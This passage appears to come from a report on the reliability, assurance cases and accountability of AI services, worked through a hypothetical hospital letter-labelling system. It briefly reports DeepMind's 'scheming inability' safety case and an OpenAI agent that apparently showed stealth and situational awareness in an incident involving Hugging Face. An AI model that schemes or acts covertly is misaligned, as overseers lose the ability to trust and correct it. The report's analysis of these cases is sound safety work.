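|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 13:23 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 | About three and a half hours later for some services | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | 14:43 | 16:55, after a first fix at 15:17 | A routing error, for the first period of errors |

None of the three services failed completely. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Sonnet models kept working while its Opus models returned errors. Sonnet 5 had a separate fault that day, which lasted 22 minutes according to IsDown's *Elevated errors for Claude Sonnet 5* (2026). Users also complained about Google's Gemini, but CircleID found no matching incident in Google's records.

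Counts of such complaints are a poor measure of an outage because they depend on how many people use a service and where they complain, and do not show how many requests failed. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reported more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT in the United States alone. The tracking service Pulsetic, which gathers its own reports, recorded peaks of 11 an hour for ChatGPT (*Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex*, 2026) and 185 an hour for Claude (*Elevated errors for multiple models*, 2026).

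Reports from that week did not establish a common cause. The evidence for shared infrastructure is strongest for Claude and Grok, which failed within about seven minutes of each other. In June, Constantin (2026) had reported in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that Anthropic was renting Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre, for $1.25 billion a month. After the outage, SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Xinhua does not name these partners, and Anthropic did not identify an outside provider, so the link between the two outages is likely but unconfirmed.

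ChatGPT's errors are harder to connect to Memphis, because they began 80 minutes after Claude's and OpenAI gave a different explanation. Some reports blamed Cloudflare or Microsoft's cloud service Azure, but according to CircleID neither had reported a major incident at the time.

Another explanation is that people who could not use Claude or Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The delay fits this, but extra traffic would not obviously cause a routing error. OpenAI could test this explanation by checking whether requests rose sharply between 13:23 and 14:43.

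If Claude and Grok failed from a shared cause, it is more plausible that ChatGPT's outage overlapped with theirs by coincidence. Suppose each of the three services has about 15 three-hour outages a year, which makes it available 99.5 per cent of the time. If all three failed independently, they would be down together about once in 900 years. But once a single cause has stopped Claude and Grok for three hours, the chance that an unrelated ChatGPT outage overlaps with theirs is about one in 100. A cluster of outages like OpenAI's in July would raise that chance further.

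The best backup arrangement for a customer depends on which explanation is correct. If Claude and Grok share a data centre, neither is a good backup for the other, but ChatGPT could still be a good backup for either. If displaced users caused the ChatGPT outage, a customer would need reserved capacity at the backup provider, because other customers will switch to it at the same time.

### A model that stays up but changes

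Availability figures do not show when a service still answers every request but answers differently. For 34 days in 2026, Anthropic ran Claude Code with a lower default reasoning effort, and a customer who counted only missing replies would not have noticed the change.

Chen and colleagues come closest to measuring how often a service returns invalid answers without an error message. This happened in 14.5 per cent of the severe incidents. Most of these involved low-quality answers, and the rest involved faulty content filters that let harmful text through or blocked legitimate requests. For instance, an overly strict filter at the hospital's supplier could reject letters about self-harm, which are often urgent.

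Even an improved model can disrupt a service built around the old model's behaviour. Suppose a new version of the labelling model does better on the supplier's tests but replies "Urgent." with a capital letter and a full stop. The hospital's software would reject this reply, so every urgent letter would go to the manual queue.

A change in which letters the model misses would be harder to notice. If the new version missed 1.5 per cent of urgent letters instead of 2 per cent, but the checking model missed 80 per cent of those letters instead of 50 per cent, the number that both models missed would rise from 0.5 to 0.6 a day. The hospital therefore has to test the two models together whenever either changes.

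A supplier's own changes can also break its internal services. In one incident, OpenAI made a configuration update that was incompatible with the running version of an internal service. That service could no longer retrieve essential user data, so logins and other requests failed across ChatGPT, Codex and the API. Engineers restored service by reversing the update, but an undetected bug in the deployment system then led to a second round of errors.

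A customer can protect itself from model changes by pinning a version, which means requesting a fixed, dated model instead of the newest one. Pinning does not cover the software and hardware that run the model, which caused Anthropic's three bugs of 2025. It also ends when the supplier retires the version. From that day every request to the old model fails, and the outage lasts until the customer moves to another model. Unlike with other outages, the customer can know the date in advance.

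The hospital can use the notice period to run both versions side by side. For two weeks the new version would label every letter while the service continued to act on the old version's labels. About 700 urgent letters would arrive in that time. Staff would need to read only the letters on which the versions disagreed. If the versions disagreed on 2 per cent of letters, that would be 20 a day, or a third of one person's work. Staff would miss letters that both versions mislabel, so the hospital should also run the new version on its 400 old urgent letters.

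### Waiting and reading by hand

The simplest response to a short outage is to wait. If the software stores unlabelled letters and resends them when the service returns, a three-hour outage delays some bookings by three hours and harms nobody. This works only if the supplier accepts the backlog and nobody has thrown the letters away or given them a default label.

For longer outages, the hospital needs people. One person can read about 60 letters a day, so reading all 1,000 takes 17 people. A smaller team can still help by slowing the growth of the queue. If L is the longest a letter can wait, A the number of letters arriving each day and r the number that staff can read, the longest outage without a late letter is:

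T = L × A ÷ (A − r), as long as r is less than A

The formula assumes that staff start reading the letters immediately, in order of arrival, and that the model clears the rest as soon as it is working again.

| People reading | Letters read a day | Longest outage without a late letter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 days |
| 5 | 300 | 2.9 days |
| 10 | 600 | 5 days |
| 15 | 900 | 20 days |
| 17 | 1,020 | No limit |

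The first five readers add less than a day, while going from 10 to 15 adds 15 days. A hospital that can find only five readers would do better to change the order in which they read.

If the checking model is still running, it could move the letters it considers urgent to the front of the manual queue. If it picked out 45 of the 50 urgent letters and 8 per cent of the routine ones, staff would have about 120 letters to read first, which is two people's work. The other five urgent letters would stay in the queue without being booked as routine. If the checking model replaced the labelling model instead, it would miss 10 per cent of urgent letters, or five patients a day, compared with fewer than one when both models work.

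### Other models and a safe stop

A second provider for the labelling model would keep the service automatic. *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article on the September outages, gives three conditions for a fallback that works: it runs on different infrastructure, somebody has tried it beforehand, and switching to it requires no change to the program. The last condition is easy to overlook. Staff can change the provider's address in minutes if it is a setting, but they may need half a day to release a new version if it is part of the code.

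A hospital would also have to write instructions that suit the second model and measure its miss rate on the hospital's letters. The second model's provider would need permission to receive patients' records, which nobody will obtain during an outage. The hospital would also have to decide in advance when to switch, because switching after every failed request would send letters back and forth between two models that make different errors.

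A simpler model from the same provider is easier to arrange as a fallback but offers less protection. Anthropic's Sonnet models stayed available during the main outage of 3 September 2026, so a customer could have switched from Opus to one of them. But Anthropic also recorded an incident on 18 September 2025 that affected every model except Sonnet 4.0.

Cornelißen considers a model on the customer's own hardware the most independent choice, and points out that it does not have to be the strongest model. It would keep working if the cloud region that both suppliers rent went down. The hospital could use it to sort the manual queue, where an error does less harm than a wrong booking, but would need to buy the machines and have someone maintain them.

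If none of these is available, the service should stop in a state that does no harm. The referral service cannot yet do this, because the booking system has a two-day limit for unread letters, and a long outage would turn a visible backlog into wrong bookings that nobody can see. The hospital could instead leave every unread letter in the queue, raise an alarm as letters approach the limit, and ask family doctors to telephone about urgent patients. The doctors know which patients they are worried about, and 50 calls a day is far less work than 1,000 letters. The hospital would need a current list of telephone numbers and a member of staff authorised to give out early appointments.

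### Backups that stop working before anyone needs them

A fallback can break without anybody noticing, because nobody is using it. Its access key may expire, its supplier may retire the pinned model, or the people who knew how to do the work by hand may take other jobs. The main service can have similar problems, but people notice them when the next request fails.

The Microsoft records contain faults of this kind, though neither study measured how fast backups decay. Chen and colleagues describe an incident in which a monitor's report showed that an application's secret keys had expired, and they list expired credentials among operators' common mistakes. Ranganathan and colleagues include a severe incident that engineers were slow to detect because the endpoint received so little traffic, and an unused backup receives none. The bug in OpenAI's deployment system likewise became apparent only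 after engineers had reversed the faulty update.

Safety engineers have a standard calculation for equipment that stands idle until an emergency. Let λ be the average number of hidden breakdowns a year and τ the time between tests, in years. If each test finds and repairs any breakdown, the average probability that the backup is broken when somebody needs it is:

q = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ)) ÷ λτ

For frequent tests this is close to λτ ÷ 2, because a breakdown remains hidden for half the interval on average.

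Suppose the hospital's second-provider arrangement breaks once a year on average. The last column below shows how many hours a year neither provider is usable, if each is down for 44 hours and a fifth of that downtime overlaps.

| Time between tests | Probability that the backup is broken | Hours a year without either |
|---|---|---|
| A week | 1 per cent | 9 |
| A month | 4 per cent | 10 |
| A year | 37 per cent | 22 |
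| No test for two years | 86 per cent, at the end of that time | 39, at that rate |

If the backup has gone untested for two years, it saves the hospital only about five of the 44 hours, though the dependency map still shows two providers. Monthly testing recovers nearly all of the possible benefit, and weekly testing adds little more.

The hospital could avoid separate tests by sending the second provider 5 per cent of its letters every day. An expired key would then show up within hours, and staff could compare the two models' labels on real letters. But if the second model misses more urgent letters than the first, a few patients will be worse off on ordinary days. The hospital can remove most of that risk by having the first model label the same letters and acting on its labels while it is available.

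Manual sorting also needs practice. Once a month, the readers on the emergency list could sort a morning's letters without seeing the models' labels. The exercise would show whether they can still log in and whether 60 letters a day is realistic. At least one session should be unannounced, since a team with a week to prepare may do much better than one that learns of an outage at nine in the morning.

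## Assurance cases for a component and for the system around it

By now the hospital has a table of failure modes, a fault tree, a list of unsafe control actions, a dependency map and a plan for outages. Someone still has to decide whether the referral service is good enough to run. An assurance case sets out the reasons for that decision so that a sceptical reader can check them.

*A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) links much of the interest in such cases to the Piper Alpha disaster, in which explosions and fire on an oil platform killed 167 people. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety cases for the most advanced AI models have attracted significant interest since 2024, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks.

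### Claims, arguments and evidence

Bloomfield and Rushby build an assurance case from claims, evidence and argument. A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings. Evidence is the observations, measurements or experiments that justify some of the claims. The argument combines these claims step by step until they support one top claim.

Suppose hospital staff misfiled about one urgent letter a day before the referral service began, and the hospital will accept the service if it does no worse. The top claim is then that, on average, no more than one urgent patient a day still has no early appointment two days after their letter arrives. This claim covers both wrong labels and delays in the clerk's queue.

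| Lower claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The labelling model misses at most 2 per cent of urgent letters | The supplier's tests |
| The checking model catches at least half of those misses | Both models' labels on the hospital's 400 old urgent letters |
| The clerk decides every disputed letter within a day, with at most 5 per cent errors | Queue records and a second reading of some letters |
| Outages and unreadable replies misdirect at most 0.15 per cent of urgent letters | Outage records and software tests |

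The fault tree supplies the argument. With these figures it gives 0.6 wrong bookings a day, which is below the limit of one.

The comparison with staff makes the top claim easy to understand, but it may set a low standard. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that developers often compare AI with existing human or automated systems that nobody formally certified.

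A good case also records the doubts about it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, call these doubts defeaters, and require whoever writes the case to refute each one or accept it as a remaining risk before the case is finished. One defeater here is that the checking model's catch rate is based on only eight missed letters, of which it caught four. Its true catch rate could be as low as 16 per cent. At that rate there would be 0.92 wrong bookings a day, so the top claim still holds, but only narrowly.

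Another doubt is whether the supplier's test results apply to the hospital's letters. Suppose the labelling model missed 170 of the supplier's 10,000 urgent test letters, or 1.7 per cent. The 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate is then 1.9 per cent, which is within the claimed limit of 2 per cent. But the claim is about future letters, so the supplier also needs a reason to think that its test letters resemble them, and it has never seen the hospital's letters.

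### Modules joined by assumptions and guarantees

Neither the supplier nor the hospital can write the whole case alone, because the supplier cannot see the hospital's letters and the hospital cannot see inside the model. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes the usual solution, in which a manufacturer builds its case on its suppliers' cases. Each supplier writes a module that ends in a guarantee, G, and lists the assumptions, A, under which the supplier vouches for G.

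For the labelling model, they might be:

- **A:** The letters are typed, the patients are adults, and the hospital requests the model version that the supplier tested.
- **G:** The model misses at most 2 per cent of urgent letters.

If S is the claim about the whole system, the case needs all of the following.

| What has to be true | Who has to show it |
|---|---|
| Whenever A holds, G holds | Supplier |
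| A holds in this hospital | Integrator |
| G, together with the rest of the service, is enough for S | Integrator |

The supplier's tests can support only the top row, and experience in aviation suggests that the other two rows deserve at least as much attention. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They attribute the accidents to requirements that did not cover every hazard. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not accounted for the failure of a single sensor.

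The integrator should be able to check each assumption, preferably for every letter. The hospital's software can read the date of birth and send letters about children to staff, and it can check the version name returned with each label. The guarantee should cover anything that only the supplier controls. Three bugs at Anthropic in 2025 made answers worse without any change to the models, so a hospital that checked only the version name would not have noticed them.

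McGeorge and Glomsrud, of the Norwegian assurance company DNV, arrived at a similar method while assessing an autonomous ferry. They first tried to write one case for the ferry's safe navigation, but it needed too many claims and connections between them, and the companies involved did not necessarily want to show one another all their details. They then wrote a contract of assumptions and guarantees for each main component. For example, the component that monitors the surroundings guarantees predictions of where obstacles will be, and the component that plans the ferry's movements assumes that it receives them. Each contract and each link between contracts has its own module. DNV's recommended practice for AI-enabled systems, DNV-RP-0671, also takes a modular approach.

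To find weaknesses in a contract, McGeorge and Glomsrud ask whether the guarantee could fail even if every assumption held. The labelling model's guarantee fails this test at the second hospital. The letters there meet the stated assumptions, since they are typed, concern adults and go to the right version, but half of the urgent ones mention the crucial symptom late, and the model misses 10.5 per cent of the urgent letters. The supplier could add an assumption that no more than one urgent letter in 20 mentions the symptom late. Alternatively, it could guarantee a miss rate of 1 per cent for urgent letters that mention the symptom early and 20 per cent for those that mention it late, and let each hospital work out its own overall rate. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes contracts of this second kind, in which the guarantee depends on the situation and one component's guarantees serve as evidence for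 the next component's assumptions.

McGeorge and Glomsrud check a link between components by asking whether a guarantee could be true while the assumption that relies on it is false. Suppose the hospital's scanning software guarantees that every letter reaches the model as text. A handwritten letter arrives as text, though perhaps garbled, so the scanner's guarantee holds even though the model's assumption that the letter is typed is false. Each component would pass its own assessment. The hospital could fix this by having the scanner detect handwritten letters and send them to staff, or by asking the supplier for a guarantee that covers them.

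### When a children's clinic joins

A new children's clinic starts sending the service 100 letters a day, five of them urgent. The supplier's guarantee is still true, but it does not cover these letters, and nobody has shown whether the model reads them well.

Suppose it misses 20 per cent of the children's urgent letters, while the checking model and the clerk do as well as they do for adults. The service then misdirects about 10.7 per cent of the children with urgent letters, or 0.53 a day. Adding the adults brings the total to 1.13 wrong bookings a day, so the top claim is false. The supplier has not broken any promise, and the service handles adults exactly as it did before.

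The average could also hide the higher risk to children. If the clinic sent only two urgent letters a day, the total would be about 0.8, which is within the limit, but each child whose letter was urgent would still have about nine times an adult's risk. The hospital therefore needs a separate claim for children.

Until it has evidence for one, it can have staff read the clinic's letters, which is less than two people's work. A short test would reveal a very bad miss rate. If the model missed 20 per cent of urgent letters, it would have less than a 5 per cent chance of labelling 14 in a row correctly, and the clinic sends that many in three days. To support a miss rate of 2 per cent, the model would have to label 150 urgent letters without a miss, which would take 30 days to collect.

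### When the version changes

The supplier later retires the old version and offers a new one, which it guarantees will miss at most 1.5 per cent of urgent letters. The hospital, it seems, could simply replace the old module with a better one.

However, the hospital measured how many of the old version's misses the checking model catches. If the checking model catches only a fifth of the new version's misses, the claim that it catches at least half is false, and wrong bookings rise from 0.60 to 0.68 a day even though the supplier has kept a stricter promise. The top claim still holds, but the hospital can know this only by testing the two models together again.

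*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* contrasts this with aircraft software, which stays fixed after certification. The hospital cannot freeze a model that its supplier maintains, so the case should include an expiry date and list what would end its validity sooner.

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows why an expiry date may not be enough. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* observes that the case relied on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers want because they make a product more useful. By adding them, the developer would undermine the case. The reviewers wanted the case to specify what observed behaviour would make it invalid. The hospital could use its nightly test this way, suspending the case if the labelling model, which usually misses eight of the 400 old letters, missed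 more than 12.

### Parts assured before anyone knows their use

In ISO 26262, the road-vehicle safety standard, a "safety element out of context" is a safety-related part that a supplier develops without a particular vehicle system in mind. The supplier assumes a use, develops the part for it and passes its assumptions on to the buyer. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, part of the chip maker's safety documents, requires the system integrator to verify and fulfil all of these assumptions. This is difficult when a car maker, its suppliers and a chip maker have to divide the work, a problem that *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) examined soon after the standard appeared.

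Civil aviation is stricter about software. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but assesses software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft.

McDermid and colleagues draw on their experience with the electric motor to support the stricter view. The motor was harder to analyse in every possible arrangement than in an actual car, because the same failure can have different effects depending on the arrangement. If a motor that drives one rear wheel suddenly loses power, the car may pull to one side, whereas losing a motor that drives the whole axle may mainly slow it down. The motor's supplier has to examine both arrangements, and others that manufacturers may never build.

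The developer of a general-purpose language model cannot list every use in advance. The labelling model's supplier avoided this problem by guaranteeing its model for only one task, labelling typed letters about adults. A narrow guarantee is easier to support but useful to fewer customers, as the children's clinic found.

### From general-purpose model to system

McDermid and colleagues propose an assurance case with separate layers for the general-purpose model, the model adapted to one purpose, and the system. The structure comes from *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), which applies it to both narrow and general-purpose AI. In the referral service, the layers could look like this.

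| Layer | Example | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | The language model that the supplier adapted | Tests of dangerous abilities, and experts' attempts to provoke harmful answers |
| Purpose-specific model | The labelling model | Tests on referral letters, and checks of the training data |
| System | The referral service | The fault tree, joint tests of the two models, and queue records |

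An ethics argument sits above all three layers. It justifies to the people affected the trade-offs between safety and other aims, such as privacy and fairness.

For the purpose-specific layer, McDermid and colleagues recommend AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems), guidance from the University of York. An AMLAS argument explicitly assumes that engineers have already worked out what the wider system needs from the model. The developer argues that the training data, development process, tests and final installation meet those needs. The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, so a training set without children's letters would be incomplete for a service that includes the new clinic. People other than the model's developers should carry out the final tests.

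ISO/PAS 8800, which was still in preparation when McDermid and colleagues wrote, covers AI in road vehicles. Like AMLAS, it extends established safety engineering and treats the AI as part of a larger system.

The weakest connection is between the general-purpose model and the model adapted from it. If a developer shows that its model will not help anyone build a weapon, the hospital still doesn't know how often the model overlooks a symptom on the second page. McDermid and colleagues would like the developer's analysis to identify failure modes that customers could use in their own analyses.

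### A robotics firm tries to reuse a developer's case

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (August 2026) tested whether a customer could build on a developer's published case. They invented a company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people in places such as car factories. RobotCorp wants an AI coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. Over 12 weeks, four people took the roles of safety experts and decision-makers and tried to use DeepMind's case as a module in RobotCorp's own.

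DeepMind claimed that the model could not do severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. For RobotCorp, this claim met none of the conditions that a component's assurance case has to meet.

| Condition | Problem for RobotCorp |
|---|---|
| The assumptions hold for the customer | The case covered use inside Google and relied on Google's own oversight |
| The guarantee is enough for the customer | The case ruled out only "severe harm", far above what RobotCorp could accept |
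| The guarantee follows from the assumptions | DeepMind's researchers and outside reviewers had found defeaters that nobody had resolved |

DeepMind had not defined severe harm in the case, so the outside reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. RobotCorp's limit for harm from faulty code was $10 million, and the company also needed a very low risk of injury to any worker. A $500 million accident would have been compatible with DeepMind's guarantee but 50 times RobotCorp's limit.

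Barrett and colleagues argue that the case depended on controls around the model, so it was not really about the model's inability to do harm. RobotCorp would get the model without those controls.

The team had to write its own case and changed its plans while doing so. It limited the agent to product software instead of general use across the company. The case covered the agent as RobotCorp had configured it, but not the underlying model, and its claim was valid for three months. If the agent moved to a later version of Gemini, it would need new validation before it could add code again. Even with these limits, the team did not have enough evidence to justify deployment, so the decision became whether to pay for further development and evidence.

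The trial is limited because RobotCorp is fictional, the team gathered no evidence about its own new safeguards, and it tried to reuse only one published case. Stephen Barrett also led the earlier outside review, so the trial is not an independent check on that review's criticisms. DeepMind had not written its case for customers, and the reviewers could not tell whether the company had used it for a real decision or meant it as research. The trial is therefore good evidence that a customer cannot simply import a case written for another setting, though it shows little about the quality of DeepMind's work.

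Barrett and colleagues ask developers to supply customers with the kinds of information that makers of other safety-critical parts already provide:

- the conditions under which the developer's claim holds, and what the integrator must do to meet them
- an analysis of how the model can fail or be attacked, with figures for its reliability
- results of capability tests, tied to an identified configuration, in a form that customers can use in their own analysis.

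For the hospital, these would be the assumptions about typed letters and adults, a measured rate for each row of its failure mode table, and miss rates by type of letter for a named version. The conditions of use would be the hardest to write for a general-purpose model, because of the problem McDermid and colleagues had with the motor. A developer could start by writing them for a few common uses, such as programming or sorting documents.

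A case that did not depend on the customer's controls would be even more useful. One approach is to show that the model is unable to do the harm in question, but Barrett and colleagues expect such arguments to fail for the most capable models. Another is to show that the model is aligned, meaning that it reliably behaves as intended, and so would do no harm in any setting. They know of no case that shows this. Without a case of either kind, each customer must design and justify its own controls, which they consider a major structural problem for a technology with millions of downstream users.

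### "Safe AI" or "safe use of AI"

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that developers put too much effort into making "safe AI" and too little into the "safe use of AI". They propose treating the model as an untrusted part, checking it from outside and designing the system so that no single failure can cause an accident.

In their 2024 report, Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if a system runs for n hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about even. Airliners need a critical failure rate of about one in a billion hours, which would take around 115,000 years of testing to show. Engineers can do better if they understand the design. If they are 95 per cent confident that it contains no dangerous faults, n hours without failure make a further 10n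 likely. Nobody understands a large neural network well enough to justify that confidence, so Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to rely on simpler parts around it.

The referral service suits this approach. Its purpose is specific, so the hospital can work out how dependable it must be. The labelling model can only return a label, and the software rejects anything except the two permitted words. A phrase search can catch some of the letters the model misses, provided it doesn't miss the same ones. The hospital can therefore make a reasonable case without knowing much about how the model would behave elsewhere.

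Those who want the model itself to be safe argue that people will use it in ways nobody has listed. McDermid and colleagues note that people can download a general-purpose model and apply it directly to many tasks. There may then be no integrator to check the assumptions and no guard around the model. In that case, only the developer could have made the model safer before people downloaded it.

They also point to harm that involves no failure. If a model gives correct instructions for making a biological weapon, it has done what its user wanted, and that user has no reason to add a safeguard. A hospital's assurance case, however good, does not reduce this danger.

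Bloomfield and Rushby accept part of this. In their 2025 paper, they acknowledge that harm can come from a system's capabilities rather than its failures, and call for research on protection both inside and outside the system. In their 2024 report, they also concede that a general-purpose tool should have stronger assurance than any single application because it will face more demands, although such assurance seems harder to achieve.

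They nevertheless call the alignment of opaque models intractable and urge people to stop attempting it, which goes further than their argument supports. The difficulty of proving that a model is safe is a good reason not to depend on its good behaviour alone, but it doesn't justify giving up on improving that behaviour. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the isolation meant to protect outsiders was missing. A model that stopped when it saw signs of a real target would have prevented harm that the test environment did not.

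The same paper describes artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) as remote and attention to existential risks as a distraction. Progress since then has put that forecast in doubt. By August 2026, Bloomfield had co-authored the RobotCorp paper, which cites the stealth and situational awareness that an OpenAI agent showed in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The RobotCorp paper treats the incident as mainly a security engineering problem, but it also takes seriously the argument that human concepts may be inadequate for keeping a superintelligent system safe.

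An opaque model needs outside checks however capable it becomes, and a more capable one can do more damage without them. Greater ability also makes the checks harder to build, because a guard has to recognise a bad output. A short program can check that a reply is either "urgent" or "routine", but it cannot judge a long piece of software or a series of actions on the internet. Bloomfield and Rushby expect that checking such work will probably require more AI, and the customer then needs a reason to trust that AI.

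The balance therefore depends on what the model can do in a given system. The hospital can rest most of its case on the parts around the labelling model as long as the model only returns labels. If the hospital later allowed the model to write to patients and change their appointments, the guarantee about missed letters would cover very little of what could go wrong, and the hospital would need much stronger evidence about the model itself.

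## Who is responsible when a component's failure causes harm

An assurance case divides the work of justifying a service between the supplier and the hospital, but it does not settle who is accountable to a patient who is harmed. Suppose a family doctor mentions a patient's only alarming symptom on the second page of a letter. Both models label the letter routine, nobody at the hospital reads it, and the patient sees a specialist seven weeks late, after a tumour has spread.

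Asking who is responsible could mean asking who caused the delay, whose job it was to prevent it, who deserves blame, or who owes the patient money. These questions may well have different answers.

### Cause, task, blame and compensation

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) builds on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to separate different meanings of "responsibility".

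| Kind | Question | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Who or what helped to bring the harm about? | Being a necessary element of a set of conditions that was enough for the harm |
| Role responsibility | Whose job was it to prevent the harm? | Having a task, or a moral or legal duty, that comes with a role |
| Moral responsibility | Who deserves blame? | Causing the harm, having a real choice, being able to foresee the result, and falling short of a duty or a standard of care |
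| Legal liability | Who must pay or face punishment? | For negligence: a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused and the duty was meant to prevent |

The test for a cause closely resembles the test for a minimal cut set. The two models' misses form a minimal cut set, so each miss is a cause of the late appointment. Another cause is the hospital's decision to let the booking system act on an unchecked label. Nobody needs to decide which cause was most important.

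Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary for blame and for liability, but not sufficient for either. They mention that NHS England advises safety incident investigators to avoid the word "cause" because readers associate it with blame. Distinguishing causal responsibility from blame and liability would let investigators use the word without accusing anyone.

An AI system can cause harm and can have a task, but Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot bear moral or legal responsibility, because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act otherwise. An inquiry that concludes only that the model was wrong has identified a cause, but still has to examine the people and organisations behind the model.

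Whether someone owes compensation can also differ from whether they are to blame. An employer may have to pay for an employee's negligence even if the employer did nothing wrong, and a manufacturer may have to pay for harm caused by a defective product however careful it was. Conversely, a clerk who carelessly mislabels a letter has failed in a task, but there is no harm to compensate if a colleague corrects the label in time.

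Porter and colleagues warn that the person nearest the accident tends to attract all the responsibility. Researchers call this person a "liability sink" when they carry the legal liability, and a "moral crumple zone" when they carry the blame. The second term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver, who had been negligent, pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving unit, despite well-documented engineering failures.

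The hospital's clerk could end up in the same position. When more disputed letters arrive than the clerk can read, the record shows the clerk's name beside each late decision. But Porter and colleagues require a role to be achievable with the support available, and the clerk did not have enough support to read every letter.

### How chains of suppliers blur the answers

These distinctions are fairly easy to apply inside one organisation. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) examines services whose parts belong to several organisations and are linked by data passing between them. It finds that typically no one is in overall control.

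Causes become harder to trace because the chain keeps changing. A supplier may update a model, and successive requests may pass through different services. A customer who notices odd results may not be able to tell where in the chain they began.

Tasks can be left undone because each organisation controls only its own part of the system. The labelling model's supplier may assume that the hospital checks the labels, while the hospital assumes that the supplier will tell it about any change that affects them.

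Blame depends partly on what somebody could have foreseen. Cobbe and colleagues argue that a company usually knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those parties deal with, but little beyond that. They call this limit the accountability horizon. For example, neither of the hospital's model companies knew that the health authority was using their labels to fund appointments. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no party can assess the risk reliably, because none knows enough about both how a model was made and how it is used.

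Liability becomes unclear because the legal roles may not match the real ones. Under EU data protection law, the customer of an AI service is likely to be the "controller", which has the main duties, while the provider is likely to be a "processor" that acts on the customer's instructions. In practice, the provider designs the service and offers it on fixed terms, and a small customer has no access to its workings.

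*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds two reasons why risks stay hidden. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential for commercial reasons, and a risk may come from combining several parties' technologies, so that it appears only in use. The paper proposes allocating responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. It also describes holding one member of the chain responsible for the whole outcome as doctrinally incoherent. That claim is too strong for compensation, because courts in many countries let an injured person claim the full sum from one of several liable parties, which can then recover shares from the others.

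Some suppliers in a chain deserve less attention than others. Cobbe and colleagues set aside those whose supporting services do not meaningfully affect the outcome. For example, on the day of the missed letter, the cloud region supplied computing to both models but did not influence the labels. Cen and colleagues regard mapping the links between organisations as a necessary step towards accountability. Such a map can show the hospital which organisations to question, but it cannot show what each one had agreed to do.

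### An owner for every control

Engineers try to settle who is responsible for each task before anything goes wrong. They name an owner for every control that limits a hazard, and that owner must have the authority to act and the information to know when to act. McDermid and colleagues describe the aim as empowering the right parties to take responsibility, which they regard as the more positive side of allocating it.

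For the referral service, the list might begin like this.

| Control | Owner | Authority | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the miss rate within the guarantee | Supplier's head of testing | Can stop a release | Test results, customers' complaints |
| Announce changes to the model or the software that runs it | Supplier's release manager | Can delay a change until customers have had notice | Record of planned changes |
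| Keep out letters the guarantee does not cover | Hospital's software lead | Can send letters to staff | Dates of birth, version names |
| Test the two models together | Hospital's patient safety lead | Can suspend automatic booking | Results on the 400 old urgent letters |
| Decide disputed letters within a day | Service manager | Can pay for more clerk hours | Age of the oldest unread letter |

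The last row lists the manager because the clerk cannot control the number of letters or the hours available to read them. The manager had the authority to act, but lacked the necessary information until the hospital added the age of the oldest letter to the manager's daily figures.

Porter and colleagues add that a well-designed role must be clearly stated, suit the setting, and not conflict with the person's other duties. Their example of a conflict is an engineer who has to deliver a product on time and also make sure it is safe. The service manager would have a similar conflict if the hospital judged managers mainly on how little they spent on staff.

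Naming an owner for each control could give the hospital a more convenient scapegoat. Agreeing the list in advance guards against this, because a person without enough authority can still refuse the role or ask for more authority. Drawing up the list also helps find controls that have no owner. For example, Carlucci and colleagues found that AI developers' frameworks make nobody responsible for pausing a system.

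The hospital cannot appoint anyone inside the supplier's company, so the first two rows exist only if the contract or the law requires them.

### What EU law requires of suppliers and builders

If the hospital is in the European Union, the following rules are the most relevant, although the one on outsourcing by financial firms does not apply to hospitals.

| Law | Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
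|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 25 | Duties along the chain behind a high-risk system | Applies from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by EU product safety laws |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Documents that developers of general-purpose models must provide | Applies since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
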